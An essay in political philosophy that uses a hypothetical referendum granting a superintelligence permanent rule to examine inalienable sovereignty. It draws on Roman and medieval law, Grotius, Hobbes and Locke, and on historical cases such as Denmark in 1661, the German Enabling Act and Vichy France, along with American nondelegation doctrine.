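# Inalienable sovereignty in Locke and Rousseau, and whether a people may authorize a superintelligence to rule it

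## The question, and the older view that a people may give itself a master

Inalienable sovereignty is the doctrine that a people cannot permanently give away its authority to govern itself, even if it wants to. Its two best-known defenders are John Locke, who argued in England in the 1680s that a legislature may not transfer the lawmaking power the people delegated to it, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot transfer its sovereignty to anyone, including elected representatives. Both men were writing against defenders of absolute monarchy, but the doctrine as stated raises the same difficulty for any ruler a people might choose, human or not.

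Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to let a superintelligence overrule the country's later decisions. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human or human institution at nearly all intellectual work, including governing. The voters have had years to think about it, nobody has threatened or lied to them, and a large majority votes yes. From then on, the machine may strike down or replace any law parliament passes and any decision the voters make in a later referendum. Has the vote given the machine a right to rule?

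The question is whether a people can vote to give a superintelligence the right to rule. A superintelligence might be able to rule regardless of the vote, and it might rule better than any parliament, but the right to rule is separate from both power and competence. To confer that right, the vote would have to create an obligation to obey that binds the minority who voted no, children who had no vote, and the majority even if it later changes its mind.

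### Terms, and five forms of authorization

The sovereign is whoever holds final lawmaking authority in a state. (Nick Bostrom uses "sovereign" differently, to mean an AI that acts on its own broad goals.) Government, in Rousseau's sense, is the subordinate body that carries out the laws under the sovereign's commission. A prime minister and a tax office, for example, belong to the government even where the people are sovereign. To override a decision is to block or reverse it after the people or their representatives have made it. A body that can override everyone else on every subject, and that nobody can override, is the sovereign by these definitions, whatever title the constitution gives it.

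To authorize someone is to give them the right to act in one's name or over oneself. One may delegate a power, letting another use it while keeping the right to supervise and to take it back, or one may alienate it, giving it away for good. A woman who moves abroad and leaves her flat with a letting agent delegates. The agent picks the tenants and collects the rent without asking her, but she can read the accounts, refuse a tenant and dismiss the agent. If she sells the flat, she alienates it. She consents to the sale as freely as she would to hiring the agent, but she keeps no rights over the flat, so she has no claim if the buyer knocks down walls she liked and she regrets selling.

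A people could authorize a superintelligence in any number of ways. Five of them cover most of the range:

1. Drafting. The AI writes laws, which take effect only if people vote for them.
2. Administration. The AI applies the people's laws, and the people can dismiss it.
3. Lawmaking for a fixed term. The AI makes laws on its own authority, but its power lapses unless the people renew it.
4. A veto over listed matters. The AI may block decisions on a short list of subjects (nuclear weapons, say, or engineered pathogens), and the veto has no end date.
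5. Permanent rule. The AI decides everything, and nobody may dismiss it.

The imagined referendum sets no limit on what the machine may rule over or for how long, and it gives voters no way to dismiss the machine, so it grants permanent rule.

It also matters whether a parliament or the people themselves vote the machine into power. A parliament holds its power from someone else, so if it gave that power to the machine, it would be something like the letting agent selling a flat she does not own. A people that votes for itself is less open to that objection.

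### The Roman grant and its medieval readers

The belief that a people may validly give itself a master is much older than Locke, and was respectable for centuries. Ellerman collects its history in *Inalienable Rights* and complains that modern readers have misremembered it. Many of the ablest defenders of autocracy based their case on consent, but modern readers tend to picture democrats who believed in consent facing autocrats who believed in force or divine right. These defenders disagreed with their opponents about whether consent had alienated the people's power or only delegated it.

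Their founding text came from Roman law. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, wrote its most absolutist formula: what pleases the emperor has the force of law. He justified this by a popular grant. The Roman people, he said, had conferred all their authority and power on the emperor by a statute he called the *lex regia*, or royal law. The *Institutes*, the textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, repeated both the formula and its justification.

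Medieval lawyers asked what sort of grant the Roman people had made to the emperor. Some read it as a *translatio*, a conveyance that left the people with nothing, and others as a *concessio*, which lent the emperor the use of a power that still belonged to the people. To decide between the two, they asked whether the people's settled custom could still repeal a written law, as an old text in Justinian's *Digest* held. Irnerius answered that this had been true while the people had the power to make laws, but no longer was. Placentinus wrote that the people had reserved nothing for itself in the transfer. Azo thought that the Roman people could perhaps still make law in his own day, since it had handed over its power once before and later taken it back. Hugolinus, who had studied under the same teacher as Azo, went further and described the emperor as an agent with a particular commission.

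Neither side won, and the standard commentary of the thirteenth century, the gloss of Accursius, recorded both opinions. In the translation in the Ames Foundation's *Political Ideas of the Thirteenth Century*, the note on the word "conferred" begins with the view that the people "no longer has this right". It then gives Azo's reply that the texts calling the emperor the only lawmaker mean that no other single person can make law alone, so the people as a body still can. Some manuscripts add that the whole debate belonged to the days when the Romans held the empire, and that everyone now took the opposite view. The gloss also remarks of the royal law itself, "Which we do not have", so generations of jurists were arguing over the terms of a law that none of them had read.

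The jurist Odofredus told a story that shows which answer emperors preferred. The emperor Henry, while out riding, asked Azo and his colleague Lotharius who held the power of the sword. Lotharius replied that the emperor alone held it. Azo said that other high magistrates held it too, so long as the emperor had not revoked their jurisdiction. Henry rewarded Lotharius with a horse and gave Azo nothing.

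The two readings remained in use after the quarrel about Rome because they fit any founding act of consent. According to Ellerman, Thomas Aquinas held that a legitimate political society needs the people's consent and that the people alienates its original authority when it sets up a ruler. Around 1310 Engelbert of Volkersdorf traced every kingdom to a *pactum subjectionis*, a pact of subjection. Marsilius of Padua took the other side in 1324, holding that the body of citizens is always the true legislator. The citizens may entrust lawmaking to others, but those others make law only in a relative sense, for a particular time, and on the citizens' authority. This position allows a lawmaker with a fixed term but not a permanent one. Democratic theory later grew from what was broadly Marsilius's position, while the theory of absolute monarchy by consent grew from the reading that Aquinas and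 Engelbert held.

### Bodin's list, Grotius's analogy and Hobbes's covenant

If a people can give its sovereignty away, it helps to know what sovereignty includes. The French jurist Jean Bodin listed its parts in the sixteenth century, and Gottschalck (2025), in *The Image of Crisis in the Danish Sovereignty Act (1661)*, sets out his list as seven rights: to make and abolish laws, to declare war and make peace, to appoint and dismiss high officials, to hear final appeals, to pardon, to coin money and to levy taxes. Bodin ranked lawmaking first, understandably, since whoever may make and abolish any law could recover the other six by statute. The list also makes it easier to imagine a partial grant, in which a people gives up the right to coin money and keeps the rest.

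The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in his 1625 treatise on war and peace that a people may transfer its sovereign rights completely to one or more persons, "without reserving any portion to themselves." Hebrew and Roman law both let a free man sell himself into slavery; the Roman rule applied to a man over twenty who let someone sell him so that he could share in the price. If one man may do this, Grotius reasoned, so may a whole people. He suggested that a people might want better government and more certain protection.

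Grotius's argument has two premises, and neither is as secure as his question makes it sound. The first is that a man may rightfully sell himself. The law books prove that some legal systems enforced such sales, but not that the seller had a right to make them. The second is that a people may dispose of its liberty as a man may dispose of his. But a majority that sells its country also disposes of the liberty of the minority and of everyone born there afterwards, while a man who sells himself disposes only of his own. The motive Grotius gives, better government, is easy to understand, and supporters of a superintelligence would promise the same thing.

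Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), here based the transfer on individual promises rather than an analogy to slavery. He argued that without a power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, people live in a war of all against all. To escape it, each person covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself to the same man or assembly, and to authorize all the ruler's actions, on condition that the others do the same. The subjects make promises to one another, but the ruler promises nothing, so no misconduct by the ruler can count as a breach that releases them. And since they have authorized all the ruler's actions in advance, they cannot disown any of them later.

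Hobbes also held that fear does not invalidate a covenant. In his account, when a defeated man promises obedience to escape death, the victor's right over him comes from the promise, not the victory. But if surrender at sword-point counts as consent, nearly any settled regime rules by consent, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether the word still has much meaning. Grotius's version strains the idea of consent less, because in it a people at least has something to gain beyond staying alive.

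### Denmark, 1660–1665

Denmark's pact of subjection was recorded in dated, signed and sealed documents, whereas most such pacts are philosophers' reconstructions. Before 1660 the country was an elective monarchy, and each new king signed a charter that guaranteed certain rights to his electors. From 1536 only the nobility elected the king, and their council of about twenty members shared the government with him. Two wars with Sweden between 1657 and 1660 wrecked this arrangement. Denmark lost a third of its territory and about a quarter of its people. The wars left the nobility much weaker and King Frederick III, who had stayed in Copenhagen through the siege, immensely popular.

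Gottschalck describes what happened next as a coup d'état. The Estates (nobles, clergy and burghers) met in Copenhagen in 1660 to deal with the ruined finances. The nobles would not give up their tax exemption. The clergy and burghers offered to make the crown hereditary, chiefly to strip the nobles of their privileges, but the nobles refused. Frederick then locked the city gates and put the army on alert, and within a few days the nobles gave way. On 18 October representatives of all the Estates knelt to him in front of the palace and swore allegiance. They went home believing they had agreed to a hereditary crown and would keep considerable political influence, as the Swedish Estates had.

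In January 1661 royal messengers brought the representatives of the Estates a document to sign. It confirmed the hereditary crown and also granted the king "absolute government and all the regalia", which the Estates had not agreed to in October. Most of the representatives signed anyway. They were already divided, the king had the soldiers, and they still hoped for the privileges he had promised during the siege.

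This Sovereignty Act relies heavily on the claim of consent. The king's secretaries wrote it in the voice of the Estates, who declare that they act unforced, after careful deliberation, and without any request or encouragement from the king. They say they are acting out of gratitude to the saviour of the country and for peace and security under a single head. Gottschalck reads this as an argument in the manner of Grotius, in which a rational people transfers its rights for its own good. The Act's account of October 1660 is plainly false. The messengers also did not ask the peasants, who formally counted as an Estate and made up around 80 percent of the population, so most of the people whose rights were given away had no part in the decision.

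Dietrich Reinkingk, one of the king's legal advisers, urged him to fix the new order in a written constitution and proposed calling it *lex regia*. The name put the kneeling Estates in the role of the Roman people. The Royal Law of 1665 gave the king every power its drafters could think of. According to the English traveller Coxe's summary in *Travels in Denmark*, the king could make, interpret and abolish laws at will, except for the Royal Law itself, "which must remain irrevocable". To cover anything the drafters had omitted, article 26 extended to him whatever anyone could say or write in favour of an absolute Christian king. *The Royal Statutes*, a page from the Danish royal collection, Kongernes Samling, gives three duties of the king: to worship God according to the Lutheran confession, to keep the kingdom undivided, and not to diminish his own power. He therefore could not return the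 power to the people, nor could they take it back.

The Danes could not have known the terms of the gift for more than forty years. According to Aarhus University's *Absolute rule and the administration*, the government first published the Royal Law in 1709. The law also made no provision for a king who was unfit to rule. In 1766 the throne passed to Christian VII, who was sixteen and had a severe mental illness, most likely schizophrenia. The court kept up an appearance of normality. His German physician, Johann Struensee, won his confidence and gained the authority to issue orders as valid as the king's own. Struensee issued almost 2,000 in about eighteen months. A palace coup removed him in January 1772, and he was executed. The people behind the coup ran the country until 1784, when the crown prince staged his own. The Estates had given absolute power to Frederick III and his heirs, but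 a century later it belonged to whoever could control the king. A people that made a machine's rule irremovable without providing for malfunction or capture would be making the same omission.

Coxe mentions an English author who, writing at the request of a Danish minister, objected to the darker accounts of the monarchy, arguing that Frederick III had not abused his power and had confirmed the privileges of the different orders. This did not persuade Coxe, because the law still recognized no power on earth above the king. He also thought the Estates could have humbled the nobility and freed the king from its control while keeping lawmaking and taxation in their own hands. The supposedly "irrevocable" Royal Law lasted 184 years, until a constitution replaced it in 1849.

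The Danish case counts less against the older view than one might expect. Someone who holds with Grotius that a free people may give itself a master can disown the case, because the king had shut the gates, quietly added the most important clause afterwards and left out four-fifths of the population. A follower of Hobbes would not even need to disown it. The older view implies that the grant would have bound the Danes if those faults had been corrected. The irrevocable clause and the lack of any provision for an unfit king are harder to disown, because both could have survived a fair vote.

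### Nozick, and why the view attracts

The older view still has defenders. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and answered, "I believe that it would." Ellerman finds the political counterpart in the same book, where individuals may transfer their right of self-government to a "dominant protective association", the leading protection agency in a territory. Ellerman thinks both contracts are void, but he credits Nozick with accepting what the logic of consent implies. He observes that most philosophers who reject the conclusion have no theory that explains why it is wrong.

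In the decade before the Civil War, six American states had laws much like the one Nozick described, allowing free Black people to become slaves voluntarily. Louisiana's statute of 1859 let them choose a master for life. A signature under such a law is poor evidence of what the signer would have wanted in a country that offered a free Black person a tolerable life. This consent is open to the same complaint as the Danish nobles' consent, and for the same reason the complaint does not refute the principle. Nozick could say that he had a different sort of signer in mind.

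The principle has a democratic appeal. Anyone who thinks that governments need the consent of the governed already accepts that a vote can create a right to rule. To annul the referendum on the superintelligence, they would have to tell citizens that their consent counts when they choose a government for four years but not when they choose one permanently. That sounds uncomfortably like the guardianship that democrats object to in kings. Adults often make irreversible choices, such as selling a house or donating a kidney, and nobody thinks their consent counts for less because they cannot undo it. On the older view, the same is true of a people's consent to a permanent ruler.

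Its supporters can also say that voters may fear their own later votes, cast in a panic or under a demagogue's influence. A revocable grant would protect them very little, because they could dismiss the authority at just such a moment. Grotius's "more certain protection" can be read this way. This fear is a serious reason for wanting to alienate a power rather than delegate it.

Pointing to coercion does not refute the older view, because the imagined referendum can be completely free and well informed. An opponent has to explain why even fully free consent cannot transfer sovereignty. Locke and Rousseau both reject the older view, but they give different explanations.

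## Locke on legislatures: why a parliament cannot hand on the power to make laws

Suppose there is no referendum, and parliament instead passes a statute giving the superintelligence all its power to make laws. Locke would have called the statute void however well the machine governed, because a parliament holds that power as the people's agent and has no right to pass it on.

Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), makes the argument in a single paragraph, §141. It is the last of four limits he sets on the legislative, his word for the person or body to whom a people has entrusted lawmaking. The legislative may not rule arbitrarily. It must govern by published, standing laws and known judges, and it may not take property without the consent of the majority or its representatives. Finally, it may not transfer its power. In steps, the argument for that last limit runs:

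1. The power to make laws comes from the people, who gave it to the legislative by a voluntary grant.
2. Whoever holds a power by grant has only what the grant conveyed.
3. This grant conveyed a power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
4. To place lawmaking in other hands is to make a legislator.
5. So the legislative cannot place lawmaking in other hands.

Locke never states the fourth step, presumably because he thought it obvious.

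Defenders of absolute monarchy by consent could accept the first premise and add that the people had given the ruler the power outright. *Delegation at the Founding* (Mortenson and Bagley 2021) quotes at length a passage in which Bodin compares the people to a man who hands over property he used to own. An owner may sell, so a ruler who owned his power could presumably sell it too. The second premise is the familiar rule of property and agency that prevents the letting agent from selling the flat.

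The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because hardly any people has left a document setting out what it granted. Locke infers the terms of the grant from what choosing a legislature involves. A people that agrees to obey laws made "by such Men, and in such Forms" has picked particular persons and a particular procedure, and the choice would be worth little if those persons could then name substitutes. Parents who name a sister as their children's guardian make a similar choice. She may hire a babysitter, but she may not sign the guardianship over to a neighbour, even one who is better with children.

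In §142 Locke repeats the rule that the legislative "neither must nor can" transfer its power. "Can" matters more, because it means that an attempted transfer is void as well as wrong. If a man promises his brother never to sell the family car and then sells it, he breaks his word, but the buyer owns the car. If the car was never his, the buyer gets nothing. On Locke's view, a parliament that tries to transfer its power is like the man selling a car he doesn't own.

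A parliament that handed on its power to make laws would also dissolve the government, because Locke lists a change of legislative among the ways a government dissolves from within (§212). The people never appointed the new lawmakers, so those lawmakers have no authority and nobody has a duty to obey them. The people may then set up a new legislative as they think best. Mortenson and Bagley point to a parallel passage about kings in §238, which Locke takes from the royalist William Barclay. A king who subjects his kingdom to a foreign ruler loses his own power and gives the foreigner no right to it. By the same reasoning, a parliament that made a superintelligence the ruler would lose its authority without giving the machine any, and nobody would hold lawful power until the people set up a new legislative.

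### What the argument leaves open

These limits apply to the legislature as the people's agent. Locke says in the same paragraph that only the people can appoint the form of the commonwealth, and nothing in §141 counts against a referendum. A parliament could not install the machine even by a unanimous vote, but a bare majority of citizens might be able to. Locke argues separately, from the limits of each person's power over himself, that there are some powers even a people cannot grant. Under §141, a parliament's transfer of its lawmaking power to a king or a foreign parliament would be void for the same reason as a transfer to a machine.

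In the 1750s the English jurist Thomas Rutherforth found a further gap in Locke's argument, though he admired it and called it decisive on the point it addressed. As Mortenson and Bagley reconstruct his reasoning, Rutherforth separated how much power a ruler has from the tenure by which he holds it. A tenant for life may have the use of a whole estate and still be unable to sell an acre. In the same way, a king with complete lawmaking power does not thereby own that power, and cannot give it away at his discretion. But Rutherforth then asked whether the people, having given the power, "could not, likewise, give a right of transferring that power". He thought they could, and wrote that such an arrangement would have many inconveniences but none that proved it impossible.

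Mortenson and Bagley doubt that this is the best reading of Locke, but it seems right as a comment on the argument in §141. The third premise describes what a grant contains, and grants can differ. If a constitution expressly said that parliament may, by a two-thirds vote, hand lawmaking to an artificial system, the premise would be false of that country. Locke could still object, but he would need a different argument. Rutherforth's reading therefore reduces §141 to a presumption that a parliament may not pass its power on unless the people have clearly said it may. It is not obvious whether an ordinary amendment clause, which lets a large enough majority of parliament change the constitution without saying how far the change may go, gives that permission.

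### Whether "transfer" includes a loan

Locke writes that the legislature cannot "transfer" a power that is only "delegated" to it. American lawyers have argued at length about the word "transfer" because their courts may have to decide how much rulemaking Congress can leave to government agencies, and both sides want Locke's support.

Mortenson and Bagley read "transfer" as alienation. They argue that Locke uses the word that way elsewhere, as property lawyers of his century did, and reserves "delegation" for powers that the giver can take back. The German jurist Pufendorf drew the same distinction, holding that some kinds of authority cannot pass to another person but that others may exercise them on the holder's behalf. Mortenson and Bagley also stress that Locke was answering Francis Bacon, who had claimed that an English Parliament could validly abolish all future Parliaments and give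 its authority to the king. On this reading, §141 rejects Bacon's claim but does not forbid ordinary delegation.

English practice gives the reading some support. In 1539 Parliament gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statutes, with exceptions protecting subjects' lives, liberties and goods. Blackstone thought the act would have been fatal to English liberty if Parliament had not repealed it under Henry's successor. James Wilson, a framer of the US Constitution, called that Parliament base and treacherous, but said the king's use of the power could not strictly be called unconstitutional. Mortenson and Bagley think such cases illustrate how a delegation can be lawful and still be a terrible idea.

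Wurman (2021), in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, replies first from Locke's own text. When Locke says in §135 that nobody can "transfer to another more power than he has in himself", he is discussing the people's original grant to the legislative. If that grant was a delegation, as Mortenson and Bagley insist, then Locke uses "transfer" for delegation too. Second, Wurman argues that early American politicians used "delegate", "transfer" and "alienate" interchangeably. When the House debated in 1791 whether the president might choose the routes of post roads, James Madison objected to "alienating the powers of the House", while two colleagues making the same complaint said "delegate" and a third said "transferred". Wurman also thinks a ban on permanent alienation would forbid nothing in America, since no Congress can bind the next one.

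Hamburger (2020), in *Delegating or Divesting?*, would drop the word "delegation". He argues that the Constitution vests legislative power in Congress, and that Congress can neither vest it in anyone else nor divest itself of it.

The evidence from §135 counts against Mortenson and Bagley but hardly refutes them, because Locke may simply be quoting a lawyers' maxim there. The fourth step of the argument is a bigger problem for them. Someone who makes binding laws for a year is a legislator for a year, and if the people granted no power to make legislators, a short appointment looks as void as a permanent one. But read that literally, the rule would also abolish town by-laws. In a dialogue Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1755, one speaker asks whether a legislature may delegate its lawmaking. Another answers, "I believe not, generally; but certainly in particular Cases it may", and cites the by-laws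 of corporations. The sensible reply is that a town council is not a legislator in Locke's sense, because Parliament can cancel its by-laws at any time. That reply favours Mortenson and Bagley, provided that Parliament really can cancel the by-laws.

Suppose a statute lets an AI set exposure limits for industrial chemicals. The limits bind factories as soon as the AI publishes them, but parliament can cancel any limit, or the whole scheme, by an ordinary vote. For Mortenson and Bagley, this is a delegation and therefore valid. It would still be a delegation, though a reckless one, if the statute covered every subject. For Wurman, validity would depend on what parliament had decided for itself. He concludes that the American founders required Congress to settle the "important subjects" and let it leave details to others. On that view, the AI may work out the numbers if parliament has fixed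 how much risk to tolerate and at what cost to industry, but it is making the law if parliament has told it only to keep people safe. Both readings would void a statute that parliament had no power to repeal.

Delegating a power comes closest to alienating it when someone else can obstruct the repeal. Wurman notes that a president can veto a bill that takes back a delegated power, and then needs the support of only a third of one chamber to keep it. He regards such a delegation as an alienation in effect. An AI with a veto over its own dismissal would be a stronger case.

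### Germany in 1933 and France in 1940

Two modern parliaments did roughly what §141 forbids. On 23 March 1933 the German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. All 81 Communist deputies and some Social Democrats were absent because they had been arrested or had fled, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. The Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution, as long as those laws left the Reichstag, the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) and the president's powers in place. The Act was to expire on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another government took office.

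On paper, the Act delegated lawmaking for a fixed term. The 444 votes in favour also made up more than two-thirds of all 647 seats, a stronger majority than the terror might suggest, although nobody knows how the Catholic Centre Party would have voted in a free chamber. Otto Wels, the Social Democrats' leader, told the house that elected representatives had never before lost control of public affairs to such an extent. Within four months the cabinet had banned every party except the Nazi Party. In February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat, which the Act had expressly protected. A Reichstag of Nazi deputies renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

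German lawyers had already argued over the question that Rutherforth's answer raises. The constitution let two-thirds of the Reichstag amend it and put no subject off limits. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator, concluded that the power to amend had no limits. Carl Schmitt had objected in 1928 that a power to amend a constitution is not a power to abolish it. In 1933 Schmitt joined the Nazi party and defended the Act as the provisional constitution of a new Germany. He also described the election of 5 March, in which the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote, as a plebiscite by which the people had accepted Hitler as leader. If the people had given Hitler power themselves, a Lockean could no longer complain that their agents had exceeded their authority. But the voters were choosing a parliament under the constitution, and no one had asked them whether to abolish either.

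The French case fits Locke's words more exactly. On 10 July 1940, three weeks after France had asked Germany for an armistice, the two chambers met at Vichy as a National Assembly and voted 569 to 80 for a law that gave the government all powers, under the authority and signature of Marshal Pétain, to issue a new constitution, and so the power to make legislators. The law also required the nation to ratify the constitution, but Pétain never put one to the nation. The day after the vote, he made himself head of state, took over lawmaking and adjourned the chambers.

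Vincent Badie, a deputy, had drafted a protest with 26 colleagues but never got to read it out. The signatories were willing to give Pétain full powers for the emergency, but they refused to vote for a bill that they believed would end the republic. Without mentioning Locke, they had distinguished between lending power and giving it away. That December, the jurist René Cassin argued from London that the Assembly could revise the constitution but could not hand that task to one man. Opponents could also cite a constitutional law of 1884, which barred any proposal to revise the republican form of government.

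The provisional government under Charles de Gaulle took this side in its ordinance of 9 August 1944, which held that the Republic had never ceased to exist in law and declared the law of 10 July void, calling it "the act known as" a constitutional law. This is very close to Locke's position in §212. But the government could not follow the doctrine all the way, because Vichy law had governed people's wages, leases and pensions for four years. The ordinance left many of those rules in force until someone specifically annulled them. A parliament recovering its power from an AI after a decade would face a worse version of this problem, especially if the AI had written good law.

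Locke's argument easily rules out the French law, but the German Act is a harder case. To condemn the Act, a Lockean has to deny that the amendment clause authorized the transfer, and judge the transfer by its effect instead of its expiry date. Both steps are reasonable, but neither is in §141. Postwar Germans wrote something like them into their constitution, which puts certain principles beyond amendment and requires any statute that lets ministers make regulations to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power.

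### What American courts allow, and algorithms

American judges apply a weak version of Locke's rule, the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its legislative power. Whittingham notes in *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* that the doctrine comes from the structure of the Constitution rather than from any express words. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the discretion. It has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) opens by calling 2025 another bad year for the doctrine.

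The case behind that remark, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a charge on telephone bills. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough from phone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but had set no rate or cap. A private non-profit company estimated the costs each quarter. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the power it delegates, and must give fuller guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy. She found that the duty to raise a "sufficient" sum set a maximum as well as a minimum.

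Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought there was no real ceiling. The charge had risen from under 4 percent of the companies' relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent, with no change in the statute. He argued that Congress had to set the rate of a tax itself, or at least cap the total.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the next large delegation case, the Supreme Court held that an emergency powers act did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. It did not rule that Congress had delegated too much. Root (2026) recounts in *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power* that Gorsuch asked at the hearing what would stop Congress from "just abdicating all responsibility" to the president. Thomas's dissent, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) summarizes it, would let Congress delegate all but its "core" powers,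 whose use can deprive people of life, liberty or property. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, points out that Thomas counts setting tariffs among the powers Congress may delegate. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency and national security powers invite abuse, but not with his remedy.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied the nondelegation doctrine to algorithms in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), and concluded that agencies could use machine learning even to make rules. Their main reason was that someone has to give a learning algorithm a mathematically precise goal, which is more guidance than most agencies get from Congress. They added that an algorithm has no business interests, unlike the coal producers whom Congress had allowed to set wages and hours for their competitors until the Supreme Court struck down the scheme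 in 1936.

The first reason was sound in 2017 but is weaker now. It fits a program that minimizes a stated quantity, such as predicted accidents, but people direct current AI systems largely in ordinary language. An instruction to regulate chemicals in the public interest is no more precise when it is given to a machine. Courts might still accept that instruction, since they have accepted similarly broad phrases when the rest of the statute gives them content. They would almost certainly strike down a statute directing a superintelligence to make whatever laws it judged best, because it would state no policy and set no limits while covering every subject of legislation.

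Congress could lawfully achieve much of the same result by another route. In the telephone case, the challengers complained that the Commission merely rubber-stamped the private company's figures. Kagan answered that the arrangement is valid if the advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that the legal question does not depend on how often the agency revises the advice. Justice Jackson doubted that there is any separate rule against delegating to private bodies.

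Justice Kavanaugh raised a different problem when he asked whom the people should blame for a bad decision by an agency independent of the president. His two remedies were to make such agencies submit their rules to Congress for approval and to let the president dismiss their heads. In June 2026 the Court largely adopted the second, striking down most of the limits that protected agencies' independence, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. In The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026), Emily Bremer expects the ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, to reshape administrative law. After the ruling, an AI regulator that no president could switch off would be difficult to defend, but it would probably be lawful for an AI to draft every rule for an official who can be dismissed, even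 if that official had signed every draft for ten years.

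## Locke on the people: what no one can hand over

These limits on parliaments and agencies don't stop a people from choosing a new lawmaker for itself. But Locke also argued that even a people can't grant certain powers by consent, because nobody has them to give.

The argument is in §135, and its second premise comes from §23 of Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*:

1. Nobody can transfer to another more power than he has himself.
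2. Nobody has absolute, arbitrary power over his own life, or over the life or property of anyone else.
3. The legislative has only the joint power of the society's members, which they gave up to it.
4. So the legislative cannot have absolute, arbitrary power over the people, however they voted.

The first premise, that no one can transfer more than he has, is an old maxim of Roman law, and hardly anyone disputes it. It applies to groups as well as individuals. If nobody in a village has any claim to the bridge, the villagers cannot sell it, even if they all sign the deed.

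The third premise is easier to doubt, because groups often have powers that no member has. A town council, for example, can grant planning permission that no resident could grant alone. A defender of absolute monarchy might therefore say that arbitrary power belongs to the people as a body, which may give it away. Locke answers that governments have no powers of their own and may rightly do only what individuals could rightly do in the state of nature, where people live without a common judge. He must therefore accept that a private person there may punish a murderer with death, and he admits in §9 that some will find this doctrine very strange. *Self-Ownership and Despotism* (Olsthoorn 2020) notes that very few philosophers before Locke had granted individuals this right. Locke defends it by asking how a king can execute a foreigner who never agreed to his laws. The question is fair, but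 it will not trouble someone who thinks states have powers of their own. Grotius, at least, could hardly object to the third premise, because he too reasoned from what one man may do with himself to what a people may do.

### What makes power arbitrary

The argument rules out only arbitrary power, which Locke explains in §§136–139. A ruler must govern by settled, published laws and known judges, not by improvised decrees. The law of nature is unwritten, and people misread it when their own interests are involved, so they form a society partly to get a written rule and someone to apply it. A ruler who kept issuing new commands would leave them as uncertain as before. Published laws also restrain the ruler, who might otherwise use his power for purposes he would not want to admit.

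The laws must also serve the public good. A government has no right to destroy or enslave its subjects, or "designedly to impoverish" them. A tariff that impoverishes a country by mistake is bad policy, but one meant to impoverish it would be arbitrary. Nor may a ruler take property without the majority's consent. Locke worries most about this under a single ruler or a permanent assembly, because either may come to think that its interests differ from everyone else's, whereas the members of an assembly that dissolves must then live under the laws they made.

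Locke uses an army to show how absolute power differs from arbitrary power. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may hang him for refusing, but neither may make him hand over a penny. Officers have absolute power in battle because an army needs unquestioning obedience to preserve itself and the country. That purpose also limits their power, which does not extend to the soldier's savings because they have nothing to do with preserving the army or the country.

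The example proves slightly less than Locke wanted. A starving garrison might need the soldiers' money to buy bread, and taking it would then serve the same purpose as sending them to the cannon. So the example supports a rule that power extends as far as its purpose requires, but not a separate ban on taking property. Under this rule, a people could give an AI absolute command of the response to an epidemic, with authority to close a city at an hour's notice and jail anyone who left. This need not be arbitrary power in Locke's sense, and it would not give the AI any authority over the city's divorce law.

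### What a people may still grant

Within these limits a people may grant almost anything. In §132 Locke says that the majority may keep lawmaking for itself, or give it to a few men and their heirs, or to one man, either for life or to him and his heirs. It may mix these forms as it sees fit. If the majority grants the power for a limited time, it may reassign that power when the time is up, but it need not set a limit.

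Locke would have objected to the Danish grant of 1661 because it left nobody to judge between the king and a subject he had wronged. He holds in §§90–91 that an absolute prince is still in the state of nature with his subjects, since they have no common judge. He could not have objected that the grant was hereditary or that it put lawmaking in one man's hands, because §132 leaves that choice to the people. He did distrust single rulers, however, and warns against them in §94. He describes early peoples who let one good man rule them with no safeguard except his character, and who were not safe under his successors until they placed lawmaking in assemblies.

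Locke's argument does not seem to require a human lawmaker. He writes of "men" throughout, but no step depends on the word. Supporters of the machine might argue that in §22 freedom means not being subject to the arbitrary will "of another man", and a machine is not a man. But the limit in §135 concerns what power the people have to give, so it applies whoever or whatever is to receive it.

A better case for requiring a human starts from what a lawmaker must be able to do. Locke's lawmaker is under the law of nature and holds power on trust, so he must presumably be able to answer for misusing it. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, as Olsthoorn explains, Locke distinguishes a man, who is a rational creature with a human body, from a person, who can recognize past actions as his own and answer for them. A person need not be human but must be "capable of a Law, and Happiness and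 Misery". A superintelligence could presumably follow a law, but nobody knows whether it could be miserable. The *Essay* therefore gives grounds for doubt about a machine lawmaker, but it doesn't rule one out, because Locke never says that only a person in this sense may make laws.

### Without God as the owner

Locke gives a theological reason for the second premise. Human beings are the "workmanship" of God and therefore God's property (§6), so they may use their lives but not destroy them, just as a tenant may live in a house but not burn it down.

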